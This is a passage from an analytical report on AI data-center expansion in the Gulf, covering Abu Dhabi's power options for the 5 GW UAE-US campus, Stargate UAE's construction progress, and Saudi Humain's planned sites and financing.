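ADNOC Gas estimates that 5 GW of power demand needs about 1 billion cubic feet of gas a day, according to Petroleum Economist's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix*. A billion cubic feet contains roughly 300 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of heat, and 5 GW over a day is 120 GWh of electricity, so the estimate implies that plants convert about 40% of the heat to electricity. That is typical of open-cycle plants, but modern combined-cycle plants convert around 60%, which would reduce the need to about two thirds of a billion cubic feet a day.

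The UAE imports about 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day by pipeline from Qatar, although some of it goes on to Oman. A 5 GW campus running on gas would need between a third and a half of that amount. The gas could come from ADNOC Gas's planned expansion, which would increase its processing capacity of 10 billion cubic feet a day by 30% by 2029. But the UAE also wants to stop depending on gas imports by the end of the decade, export more liquefied gas and supply its growing industries. ADNOC Gas now expects domestic demand to grow by 6% a year until 2030, three times the rate it forecast in 2023.

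The government can give a campus priority over these uses, and probably would for a project of such political importance, but it would then lose export income or leave less gas for factories. New gas supply would still take years to develop.

### Nuclear power

Barakah's four reactors have a combined capacity of 5.6 GW and can produce about 40 TWh a year. A 5 GW campus running constantly would use more than that. Reactors suit such a load because they run day and night and need no gas, but Barakah's output already meets a fifth to a quarter of the country's demand. If EWEC assigned that output to the campus, other plants would have to supply the customers who now rely on it.

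Karen Young of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy told Petroleum Economist that the UAE could add four more reactors. The country took about eight years to build each of its first ones, and at that pace new reactors would not be ready by 2030.

### Solar power with batteries

Masdar and EWEC are building the world's largest round-the-clock solar and battery plant, in Abu Dhabi. It needs 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW, and it will cost $6.1 billion, according to Masdar (2026).

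Supplying a constant gigawatt takes 24 GWh a day. If the panels produce at least 1 GW for ten hours, they can supply 10 GWh directly to the customer, and the batteries have to deliver the other 14 GWh. Batteries lose some energy, so charging them may take 15 to 16 GWh. The panels therefore have to produce about 25.5 GWh a day, the equivalent of about five hours at their full 5.2 GW. Clear summer days in the desert provide more than that. The batteries hold 5 GWh more than the night requires, which would cover a dusty morning but not two bad days in a row.

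Shorter winter days leave less surplus solar power. The MEED Projects database entry *EWEC/Masdar* describes the aim as round-the-clock power from April to October. If so, the plant can't supply constant power all year by itself. It could still support a constant load if connected to the grid, because many gas plants stand idle in winter. A campus powered only by such a plant would need backup generators.

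The solar project costs $6.1 billion per gigawatt to build, six to eight times as much as a gas plant. The gas plants at Al Dhafra and Taweelah C work out at $1.0 billion and $0.8 billion per gigawatt. But gas plants also need fuel. At an illustrative gas price of $5 per million British thermal units, a gigawatt would need about $380 million of gas a year by ADNOC's ratio. Fuel savings would take about 14 years to cover the difference in construction cost, ignoring interest and maintenance. Still, $6.1 billion is a fifth of what Epoch AI's figures imply for a gigawatt of data center with its chips, so a developer might well pay the extra if the solar plant would be ready sooner.

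Masdar's solar and battery plant might be faster to build, taking one to two years compared with 32 months for Taweelah C. Work started in October 2025 and the plant should come online in 2027, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UAE* (2025). As at Al Dhafra, construction began before the financing was complete. In January 2025 Masdar expected to close the loans by the middle of that year, but it did so only in mid-2026. An American developer could install panels and batteries just as fast, but would need a very large sunny site and, for a grid-connected plant, another connection study.

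Supplying 5 GW this way would take five such plants, with 26 GW of panels and 95 GWh of batteries, and would cost about $30 billion. EWEC expects the solar plants it is procuring to total more than 30 GW by 2035, so the campus would need most of that. The round-the-clock project is also meant to serve the wider grid. The UAE is therefore likely to run a large campus on a mix of solar, nuclear and gas, with gas covering the hours when solar and nuclear fall short.

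### Cooling and water

Summer heat raises a campus's demand for electricity along with everyone else's. Sharif al-Olama, an undersecretary at the UAE's energy ministry, told Petroleum Economist that cooling takes 40% of the power that the country's data centers use. At that rate, a site with 5 GW of total power would have at most 3 GW left for computers. New sites are much more efficient. At AWS's average efficiency in the UAE, the same site would have 4 GW left. Khazna, the data-center company building the Abu Dhabi campus, uses chillers that it says need 70% less energy than traditional systems.

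A campus could use less electricity for cooling by evaporating water, which carries away a lot of heat. Removing 5 GW of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 180,000 cubic metres (40 million imperial gallons) of water a day, or about 8% of Dubai's desalination capacity. Modern desalination by reverse osmosis, which pushes seawater through a membrane, needs 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so making the water would take less than 1% of the campus's power. The UAE would have to build another sizeable desalination plant and a pipeline, but water need not limit the size of the campus.

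Desalination also affects how much spare electricity there is. Many older Gulf plants use steam from power stations to distil seawater, so operators have to burn gas to produce water even when they don't need the electricity. Abu Dhabi is replacing its ageing units with reverse osmosis, as its energy regulator, Abdulaziz Alobaidli, explained in The National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026). That will let EWEC run its gas plants more flexibly, though the new water plants add to electricity demand.

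### The effect of the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran launched missiles and drones at the UAE and other Gulf states. Alobaidli said Abu Dhabi's power and water supplies continued without interruption and none of their assets was damaged. Six people told Reuters that the government is nonetheless revising its plans for the 5 GW campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

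The war also disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea. Hundt and colleagues say this has led Gulf governments to rethink how they transport energy. Gas for the UAE's power stations is less exposed to shipping disruption than the country's exports, since it comes from domestic fields and a pipeline from Qatar that does not pass through the strait. An attack on a gas plant or the pipeline would be more serious for the power supply than disrupted shipping. Turbines, transformers and batteries mostly arrive by sea. The UAE can land them at Fujairah, outside the strait, but longer routes and higher insurance could delay deliveries by weeks and raise costs.

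So far the war has not stopped new orders. AAP's *Sungrow and Masdar Sign 7.5GWh Energy Storage System* (2026) reported that Masdar signed for 7.5 GWh of batteries from the Chinese manufacturer Sungrow in May 2026. Banks financed both the round-the-clock project and Taweelah C after the fighting began, and in August The National still gave 2027 as the expected start date for the round-the-clock project. Saudi Arabia signed a contract for a 2.3 GW gas plant and launched its second battery tender. These decisions show that lenders and suppliers still trust the state buyers, but they are weaker evidence about delivery dates because most of the equipment has yet to arrive.

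### Where state backing saves time

State backing shortens the steps that depend on permission or commitment: land, the power contract, public approval, power line routes, and the decision to start building before the loans close. Several of these steps overlap, so the total time saved is less than the sum of the individual savings. Abu Dhabi might be one to three years faster than an American project that needs a new power line and faces local opposition, but it might be no faster than Hyperion or a site that installs its own turbines, as xAI did.

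The state can do little to speed up the manufacture of turbines and transformers, the construction of a large combined-cycle plant, which takes about 32 months, or the development of new gas fields. It also has to meet other customers' demand for lighting and air conditioning in August. Al Dhafra, the round-the-clock project and Taweelah C should together add 4.6 GW of firm summer capacity by 2029. If the country's peak keeps growing by 2.1% a year, as it did in 2026, other customers will need 2.2 GW of that, leaving 2.4 GW, but if it grows by 4.8% a year, they will need all of it.

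Abu Dhabi therefore looks well able to supply a 1 GW campus before 2030. Supplying the 3.5 GW needed to match the largest likely American site would require at least one more big plant or a smaller reserve. One candidate is EWEC's planned Al Nouf gas plant, which would have a capacity of up to 3.3 GW. If it takes as long to build as Taweelah C, construction would have to start by about April 2028 for the plant to run by the end of 2030, and the turbines would have to be ordered well before construction starts.

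## The UAE's 5 GW campus: what was announced and what has been built

Abu Dhabi's largest prospective electricity customer is the UAE-US AI Campus, a 5 GW project that the two countries' presidents unveiled on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build it on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) and operate it with several American companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

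The location became public only in 2026, when two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, as The Straits Times reported. Its size is less certain. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) gives 19.2 square kilometres, about a quarter less than originally announced.

A week after the unveiling, G42 and five foreign companies announced the campus's first project, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), published on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, lists their roles. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides network equipment and security. The statement lists no specific task for the Japanese investment company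 SoftBank, but SoftBank is OpenAI and Oracle's partner in the American Stargate venture. G42's data-center company, Khazna, does the building. The UAE agreed in return to invest in Stargate's American sites, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

The partners presented the cluster mainly as a place for inference. They promised "low latency inferencing" in the launch statement, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expected every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to connect its data to advanced AI models there. In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a possible export for the UAE (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). OpenAI calls Stargate a platform for "frontier-scale" computing, which could include training, but neither launch announcement mentions a large training run.

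### The 200 MW, 1 GW and 5 GW figures

Press reports use "first phase" for projects of very different sizes. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce used "Phase 1" for the launch of a 1 GW data center. Khazna divides that gigawatt into five phases, the first of which is 200 MW. A reader who read in December 2026 that the campus's first phase was complete could easily think the full gigawatt was ready.

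| | First 200 MW | Stargate UAE | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 200 MW | 1 GW | 5 GW |
| Estimated cost | $7.6 billion | $30 to 38 billion | $150 to 190 billion at the same rates |
| Chips | About 100,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs | GB300, probably newer chips later | Unknown |
| Expected users | OpenAI | OpenAI, probably also Oracle's cloud customers | American cloud companies |
| First target date | 2026 | October 2028 | None known |
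| State in December 2026 | Two finished buildings | No confirmed work on the other 800 MW | A plan, now under revision |

Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates $37.9 billion for the full cluster and $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW. The two figures may differ because "1 GW" can mean different things. Epoch AI's figure is for IT load, the power used by the computers. If the $30 billion figure is for facility power, the computers would get about 800 MW of the gigawatt, and 160 MW of the first 200 MW.

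The chip count in the table comes from The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*, which reported that the first phase would probably have 100,000 Nvidia chips. At 2.2 kW per GPU, these would need 220 MW, while a full gigawatt would power about 450,000, so the figure must refer to the 200 MW phase. Epoch AI's estimate of 253,000 H100 equivalents is also consistent with 100,000 chips, since a GB300 GPU is equivalent to about two and a half H100s. For the full cluster, Epoch AI projects eight times as much computing from five times as much power, which implies newer chips in the later buildings.

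In June 2026, the UAE Embassy promised in *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) that the "first 500MW" of the campus would come online by the end of the year. The embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* repeats the figure, and Gulf Construction also reported a 500 MW first phase. But in May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington had spoken of 200 MW.

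The 500 MW figure may include other Khazna projects. Hundt and colleagues describe a 200 MW expansion for Microsoft, part of a $15.2 billion commitment to the UAE, as "alongside" Stargate UAE. Khazna is also building a 100 MW data center in Ajman, another emirate. Together with the 200 MW first phase, these would total exactly 500 MW. This is only a guess, however, and the Ajman data center is not part of the Abu Dhabi campus. The evidence from the site supports 200 MW.

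Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026) puts the UAE's operating data-center capacity at 476 MW, the most in the Gulf. The campus's 200 MW first phase would increase that by about 40%, and the full 5 GW campus would have more than ten times the country's current capacity.

### Construction of the first 200 MW

Construction officially began with the presidents' ceremony in May 2025. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing for the first two buildings to 9 June. Preparation probably began much earlier, because Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, spoke in October 2025 of what his company had achieved "in just 12 months".

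By then the structural work was well advanced, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). G42 saved time by overlapping design and construction, with manufacturers producing prefabricated components while engineers finalised the mechanical and electrical systems. G42 said that it had bought all the equipment with long delivery times and that the first mechanical systems had reached the site.

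A satellite image from 16 November 2025 shows both buildings partly constructed. Three weeks later, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, told a conference that workers had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete for the first phase. Kamel reported that over 5,000 people were working on the site.

The Dubai contractor ALEC's reports to investors are stronger evidence than conference speeches, because a listed company has a legal duty not to mislead its shareholders. Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* reports that ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange in early 2026 that the structures were standing and that mechanical, electrical and plumbing work was well under way. ALEC Holdings' *Integrated Annual Report 2025* includes the project in AED 12.4 billion ($3.4 billion) of newly secured work. The Stargate contract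 must be worth less than that, because the total also includes work on the Lower Zakum oil field. Buildings, land and utility works for 200 MW would cost about $2.4 billion at Epoch AI's usual rate of $12 billion per gigawatt, so a contract of roughly that size is plausible.

Work continued after the war with Iran began in February 2026. The state-backed companies on the site took measures to protect their workers at the height of the fighting, according to people who spoke to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026). ALEC's revenue from building and construction more than doubled in the first half of 2026, to AED 5.8 billion, and Gulf Construction lists the Stargate Data Centre among the projects behind the increase. By September, G42 was planning some changes to protect the first phase from air attack, an industry executive and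 another person told Reuters.

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete, 18 months after land clearing began. This met the original completion date of the end of 2026, given in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). But the project missed a later, stricter target. In December 2025, Al Mubarak had promised that the 200 MW would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026, and in late October EconoTimes still described the capacity as expected.

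The war may explain that delay of up to ten weeks, but ordinary construction problems could also have caused it. Khazna's similar building in Ajman fell more than a year behind schedule.

### Finished buildings, connected power and working chips

The companies originally promised a cluster that would "go live" in 2026, which requires more than finished buildings. It is unclear how much of the 200 MW is energised or how many chips are in use.

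Epoch AI's entry for the site, updated on 18 November 2026, lists the current IT load as zero and gives 1 December as the date both buildings become operational. But the most recent image in the entry was a year old by then, so neither the load nor the date reflects a recent observation of the site.

Epoch AI estimated the December date by comparing the two campus buildings with the data center in Ajman. In November 2025 the campus buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman but were progressing faster, so Epoch AI expected all three to be ready in December 2026. The construction forecast was good. Nagraj reported that the campus buildings were complete and the Ajman data center was about to be. But as at Abilene, finished buildings may not yet be operational.

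In May 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba announced that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived in the UAE, with more on the way (UAE Embassy, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). He didn't name the site or say how many chips had arrived.

The first known US approval for G42, in November 2025, would not have covered enough chips to fill the buildings. It allowed the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which would draw about 77 MW at 2.2 kW each, or 154 MW if the limit counts Nvidia's two-GPU modules. That would still greatly increase the UAE's supply, which was only a "couple of thousand" chips at the time, according to Al Mubarak. Looser US rules since July 2026 may have made further purchases easier.

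OpenAI is the expected user, and Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips. It is less clear how OpenAI and Oracle will divide the capacity. Ellison's plan to serve UAE agencies and businesses suggests that OpenAI may not get all of it. If so, the full 200 MW would not be available for one training run.

Building design could also matter for training. In June 2025 Khazna planned data halls of up to 50 MW and AI clusters of up to 250 MW, many of them for the campus, according to Zawya's *UAE's Khazna, NVIDIA partner to build AI-capable mega data centres across MEA*. By comparison, the Ajman data center has 20 halls of 5 MW each. A 50 MW hall could hold about 23,000 GB300 GPUs close together, which would suit a training run. It is unclear whether the two finished buildings follow this design.

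### The other 4.8 GW

The remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE is more than a government aspiration because it has operators and a chip supplier. Al Naqbi said in October 2025 that Khazna was aiming to finish the whole gigawatt within three years, which would be by October 2028. But Varghese's report on G42's progress that month, *New update on Stargate UAE*, described the full timeline as still unconfirmed.

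Epoch AI projects the full gigawatt for January 2028, earlier than the builder, Khazna, expects. It assumed that construction of eight more 100 MW buildings would start over several months from December 2025. The November 2025 image showed no clear sign of them, and there is no later image to confirm that work began on time. If work started now and took 18 months, as it did for the first two buildings, the cluster could still be ready by Khazna's date, but only if all eight were built roughly in parallel.

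G42 mentioned its early purchase of equipment in an update on the first 200 MW, so the purchase probably covers only that capacity. If so, waits for transformers and cooling systems could still delay the buildings for the rest of the gigawatt.

It is also unclear how much of the money is in place. Based on the estimates above, the rest of Stargate UAE would cost about $24 to 30 billion. Khazna has raised $2.62 billion for data centers in the UAE, according to MEED's *Khazna secures $2.62bn for UAE data centre projects*. That would pay for little more than 200 MW of buildings, not including servers, and Khazna is also building several other sites in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ajman. G42 can draw on state-backed investors, so the lack of a large public loan doesn't mean the project is short of money.

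The other 4 GW of the campus is only planned. In October 2025 Maccioni, reporting for Reuters, quoted the G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi as saying he was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about it. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD and others. Such talks often come to nothing, and at the time the two governments had not finalised the deal for the campus. Microsoft's 200 MW expansion shows demand for Khazna's buildings, but it does not commit Microsoft to this site.

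Sources told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE would probably spread everything after the first phase of the 5 GW campus over several locations because of the war. G42 maintained that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

At its full size, Stargate UAE would have at most 1 GW of IT load, less than Colossus 2 and New Carlisle already have. The largest American site is likely to have 2.5 GW by the end of 2030. To reach that, G42 would have to finish the cluster and build at least another 1.5 GW beside it, and this additional capacity has no publicly confirmed tenant.

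## Saudi Arabia's projects and those of smaller Gulf states

Saudi Arabia plans even more capacity than the UAE, but construction is at an earlier stage. Most of the plans belong to Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025 by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain builds data centers, rents out computing capacity and develops AI models, including ALLaM, an Arabic language model. In November 2026 the state oil company, Aramco, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%. Aramco will contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with some of its own computing assets (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*).

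Humain's targets vary by source. In September, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reported targets of 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. Two months later, the announcement of the Aramco deal gave a target of 3 GW of data-center capacity by 2030. The 1.9 GW could be IT load and the 3 GW facility power, but cooling and losses would raise 1.9 GW to about 2.7 GW at most. Part of the increase must have another cause, perhaps the assets that Aramco is bringing in.

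Either target is large for the kingdom. Total Saudi data center capacity grew by less than 100 MW a year between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026, from 68 MW to 467 MW, according to official figures that Hancock cites. Humain alone would have to add about 400 MW a year to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, and more than 600 MW a year to reach 3 GW. In September the company said it was still on schedule despite the war with Iran.

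### The 6 GW campus east of Riyadh

Humain's largest project is a campus on 24 square kilometres at Al-Saad, about 130 km east of Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026) describes six plots of 1 GW each, which Humain would develop in two phases. The site could hold nearly all the capacity Humain wants to have by 2034.

Humain invited bids for the campus's infrastructure in spring 2026, and MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported in September that Humain had chosen a contractor. Bidders had to propose their own designs and construction methods, which can save time. The contract moves the project forward, but it doesn't show that Humain has ordered any data halls or chips for the site.

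MEED Projects' *Humain*, a database entry from May 2026, lists the Al-Saad campus with a completion date of November 2029 and a value of $47.9 billion. The date is hard to believe for the whole campus, because Humain would then have 6 GW at Al-Saad alone a year before the deadline for its nationwide target of 1.9 or 3 GW. It may apply only to the roads, utilities and other shared works. The $47.9 billion can't include chips, since it comes to $8 billion per gigawatt, less than the $12 billion that Epoch AI allows for buildings, land and utility works. At Epoch AI's rate, servers and networks for 6 GW of IT load would add about $156 billion.

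If 6 GW is the power for the whole facility, a campus running constantly would use about 53 TWh a year. That is 15% of Saudi electricity sales in 2025, and about two years of sales growth at that year's pace.

### Oxagon and its first customer

Oxagon is an industrial city on the Red Sea coast. It belongs to Neom, a $500 billion development whose other projects have often missed deadlines. Humain's partner there is DataVolt, a data-center developer founded in 2023. DataVolt's parent company, Vision Invest, has also invested in Acwa Power, a power-plant developer. Oxagon has undersea cables to Europe and Africa and land already zoned for industry.

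The project has shrunk since DataVolt and Neom first agreed on it, and the capacity due in 2028 is now one fifteenth of the original plan. In February 2025 they planned a first phase of 1.5 GW by 2028, with an investment of about $5 billion. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* reports that 1.5 GW is now the planned size of the whole campus, that the current phase is 360 MW, and that construction has started on 100 MW, due in 2028.

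The original $5 billion investment was never enough for 1.5 GW. At Epoch AI's rate, it would pay for about 420 MW of buildings without chips, which is much closer to the current 360 MW phase. In September 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reported that DataVolt wanted to shorten the development time of its $1 billion data center. That data center is probably the first 100 MW, which would cost about $1.2 billion at the same rate.

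The Dutch AI cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW of Humain's campus at Neom. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the site is due to open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than MEED's date. Nebius rents computing to other companies, so even its 50 MW may be split among several users.

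### xAI, AMD, Cisco and Amazon

In November 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, would develop a 500 MW data center with Humain, using Nvidia chips (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, 2025). The first phase would be only 50 MW (Argaam, *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia*, 2025). The companies had not revealed a location at the time (Oladimeji, *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center*, 2025), and they do not appear to have announced financing or a start of construction since.

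AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, made its first agreement with Humain in May 2025. MEED's *PIF’s Humain and US chipmakers seal multibillion-dollar deals* reported an investment of up to $10 billion in 500 MW of capacity over five years. The plan has since become a joint venture that targets up to 1 GW by 2030, with AMD and the network company Cisco as minority shareholders. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, the first 100 MW would use AMD's MI450 chips, and construction was due in 2026. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported an expansion of the partnership at the end of August, but it is unclear whether the first 100 MW is under construction.

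Amazon and Humain plan to invest more than $5 billion in Saudi Arabia. According to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025), that sum covers AI infrastructure for a planned "AI Zone", AWS services and staff training. Even if all $5 billion went into one data center, it would pay for only about 130 MW of capacity, including chips.

Humain also has a contract with a Saudi company, Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), to build 250 MW of capacity, up from an original 50 MW. The contract is now worth more than SAR 8.77 billion ($2.3 billion), according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), or about $9.4 billion per gigawatt. Its value is about seven times MIS's 2024 revenue, which Zawya's *Saudi's MIS to build AI-focused data centre for HUMAIN* puts at about SAR 1.21 billion. Another firm, Edarat, has a contract to design and supervise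 the additional 200 MW, so much of that capacity may still be in design.

Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing* lists a further joint venture with center3, a subsidiary of the telecoms group stc, for 1 GW, starting with 250 MW. It also mentions a plan to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years. If all 600,000 were Vera Rubin GPUs, they would need about 2.2 GW of IT load, more than Humain's 1.9 GW target for 2030. Humain's October 2026 plan includes 27,000 GPUs, less than 5% of the 600,000. Humain intends to install the first of these 27,000 in late 2026 and the rest in 2027.

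| Project | Announced | Financing | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Saad, east of Riyadh | 6 GW | None known | Infrastructure contractor chosen |
| Oxagon, with DataVolt | 1.5 GW | Unclear | 100 MW begun |
| AMD and Cisco venture | 1 GW | Unclear | First 100 MW due to start in 2026 |
| center3 venture | 1 GW | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | 500 MW | None known | None known |
| MIS buildings | 250 MW, perhaps 1 GW later | $2.5 billion fund planned | Contract awarded |

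The announced figures add up to more than 10 GW, but some of them probably overlap. The Al-Saad and Oxagon plans are for specific sites, whereas the AMD and xAI deals are about who will supply or use the chips. For instance, Humain could put AMD's gigawatt on one of the plots at Al-Saad, in which case the total would count that capacity twice.

### One training site or many rented blocks

Of these sites, only Al-Saad has enough announced capacity for a training run larger than the biggest American campus is likely to support in 2030. Its layout would allow such a run if the links between its plots were fast enough for their chips to work together. If the site is roughly square, it is about 5 km across, and a signal would cross it in 25 microseconds.

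However, the plan seems better suited to renting out the plots separately. Humain can build each one when it has the money and a customer, and no company has publicly committed to taking several. A single 1 GW plot would be smaller than Colossus 2 already is. The first phase has only two plots, and one tenant would need three to reach the 2.5 GW of IT load likely at the largest American site, or four if the plots' capacity is facility power rather than IT load.

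The xAI project is the clearest example of a site meant partly for training one company's models. The agreement covers "training, deploying, and scaling frontier AI models", according to Blackridge Research's *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*. But it also describes a network of data centers to complement xAI's existing clusters. At full size, the main site would have at most 40% of the IT load that Colossus 2 had in November 2026, so SpaceXAI would have little reason to move its largest runs there.

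The rest of Humain's business is in much smaller blocks. Besides the 50 MW for Nebius, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports 50 MW for an unnamed American customer. That is also the size of xAI's first phase, so the customer may be SpaceXAI, though this is only a guess. A 50 MW block could run about 14,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, enough to train useful models, but it is only 4% of the IT load at Colossus 2. Humain also holds more than 200 plots of land for possible data centers, which would help it serve many customers but would not concentrate power at one site.

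### The November 2026 loans

On 8 November 2026 Humain signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra. They are worth up to SAR 2.5 billion ($667 million) together. Nexithon Technologies gives the split:

| | Grid loan | Chip loan |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $373 million | $293 million |
| Pays for | Substations, power lines and grid connections | GPUs and their installation |
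| IT load covered | Up to 1 GW | About 25 MW |
| Loan per megawatt | $0.37 million | $11.7 million |

Humain is therefore arranging grid connections for 40 times as much computing as it is buying chips for. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that connections will become scarcer than chips. That may be right, but cost and timing are enough to explain why Humain is arranging connections first. Connecting a gigawatt takes years and costs about 1% as much as the finished data center. Chips arrive much faster and lose value as new generations come out, so it makes little sense for Humain to buy them before it has power to run them. It also still needs American permission to import them.

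Building in this order could prevent a delay like the one at Meta's Hyperion campus, where finished buildings lack power. It doesn't guarantee that the gigawatt will ever be used, and it is unclear whether all of it is for one site. The loan does not cover power stations. With cooling and losses included, 1 GW of IT load could need up to 1.4 GW of electricity, and the state power buyer, SPPC, would have to secure that supply.

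The chip loan would cover less than half the cost of servers and networks for 25 MW of IT load, which would be about $650 million at Epoch AI's rate. City AM's *HUMAIN and Infra Announce AI and Digital Financing Framework Agreement* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Humain and Infra had announced non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion to support 250 MW of data centers. The signed loans come to 56% of that money but include chips for only a tenth of that capacity. Neither side has disclosed how much Humain has drawn.

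Customers also matter because Infra's lending rules require a developer to have tenants for at least half of a project, either under contract or in advanced negotiations, by the time a loan closes. If Infra applied this to the full gigawatt, Humain would need customers for about 500 MW, but its two known blocks for outside customers total 100 MW. The rule may not apply to a loan for grid connections, but Humain would struggle to finance a gigawatt of buildings on those terms.

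### Paying for the rest

At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load, 1.9 GW would cost about $72 billion. PIF has set aside more than $40 billion for AI ventures, including Humain, according to OECD's *HumAIn* (2026). But the fund wants the companies it owns to rely on it less. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF had been "explicit" about this.

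Humain is therefore looking for money elsewhere. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. The company has begun preparing but, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), has not set a firm date or size for the offering. Davis warned that a 2029 listing would come during construction, with most of the spending still ahead. Investors would have to value a company whose largest campuses might not yet have tenants.

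Humain also plans to raise an initial $2.5 billion in debt and equity from Saudi and foreign investors for a data-center fund. People familiar with the plan said the money would help pay for the 250 MW that MIS is building, which could eventually grow to 1 GW (Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات*). The $2.5 billion would cover MIS's contract but not the chips, which would cost about $6.5 billion more.

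Aramco's cash, the two loans and the planned fund total about $5.8 billion. That would pay for roughly 150 MW with chips included, or 480 MW of buildings if tenants supplied the chips. Renting to companies that bring their own hardware is therefore the cheapest way for Humain to grow, and it makes the size of each block depend on what a tenant is willing to spend.

Humain is trying to create some of this demand itself. It plans a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or employ people in the kingdom. These start-ups could fill a good deal of capacity, but they are unlikely to need a gigawatt for one training run.

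### Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

Of the four smaller Gulf states, Qatar has the best energy supply for a large campus. The gas it pipes to the UAE could generate about 10 GW of power, by ADNOC Gas's estimate. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. If they spent it all on one Qatari site, it would pay for about 500 MW of capacity, including chips. Kuwait has rationed electricity in recent summers, which makes it a poor candidate for a load that runs day and night. AWS operates data centers in Bahrain, and a drone strike damaged one in March 2026. It is unclear whether Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman has a firm project above 100 MW, and none of the four states is known to be planning a site for very large training runs.

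## What past Gulf megaprojects say about the timetable

Khazna, the company building the UAE campus, wants to finish its first gigawatt by October 2028. Developers of large projects tend to set such dates too early, so this one is worth checking against the results of earlier Gulf projects. The UAE has finished large power plants at full size, though sometimes a year or more late, while new cities in the region have mostly remained a small fraction of their planned size. Judging by this record, the campus will probably have between 0.7 and 1.8 GW by the end of 2030, with a central estimate of 1.3 GW.

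### Forecasting from a reference class

Planners usually forecast a completion date by listing the remaining tasks and adding up the time each should take. Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, calls this the inside view. He recommends an outside view, which ignores the project's details and looks at how similar projects turned out.

In his method, reference-class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, works out how far their results differed from the original promises, and places the new project within that range. For example, if similar projects took 1.4 times as long as promised, a promise of three years becomes a forecast of a little over four.

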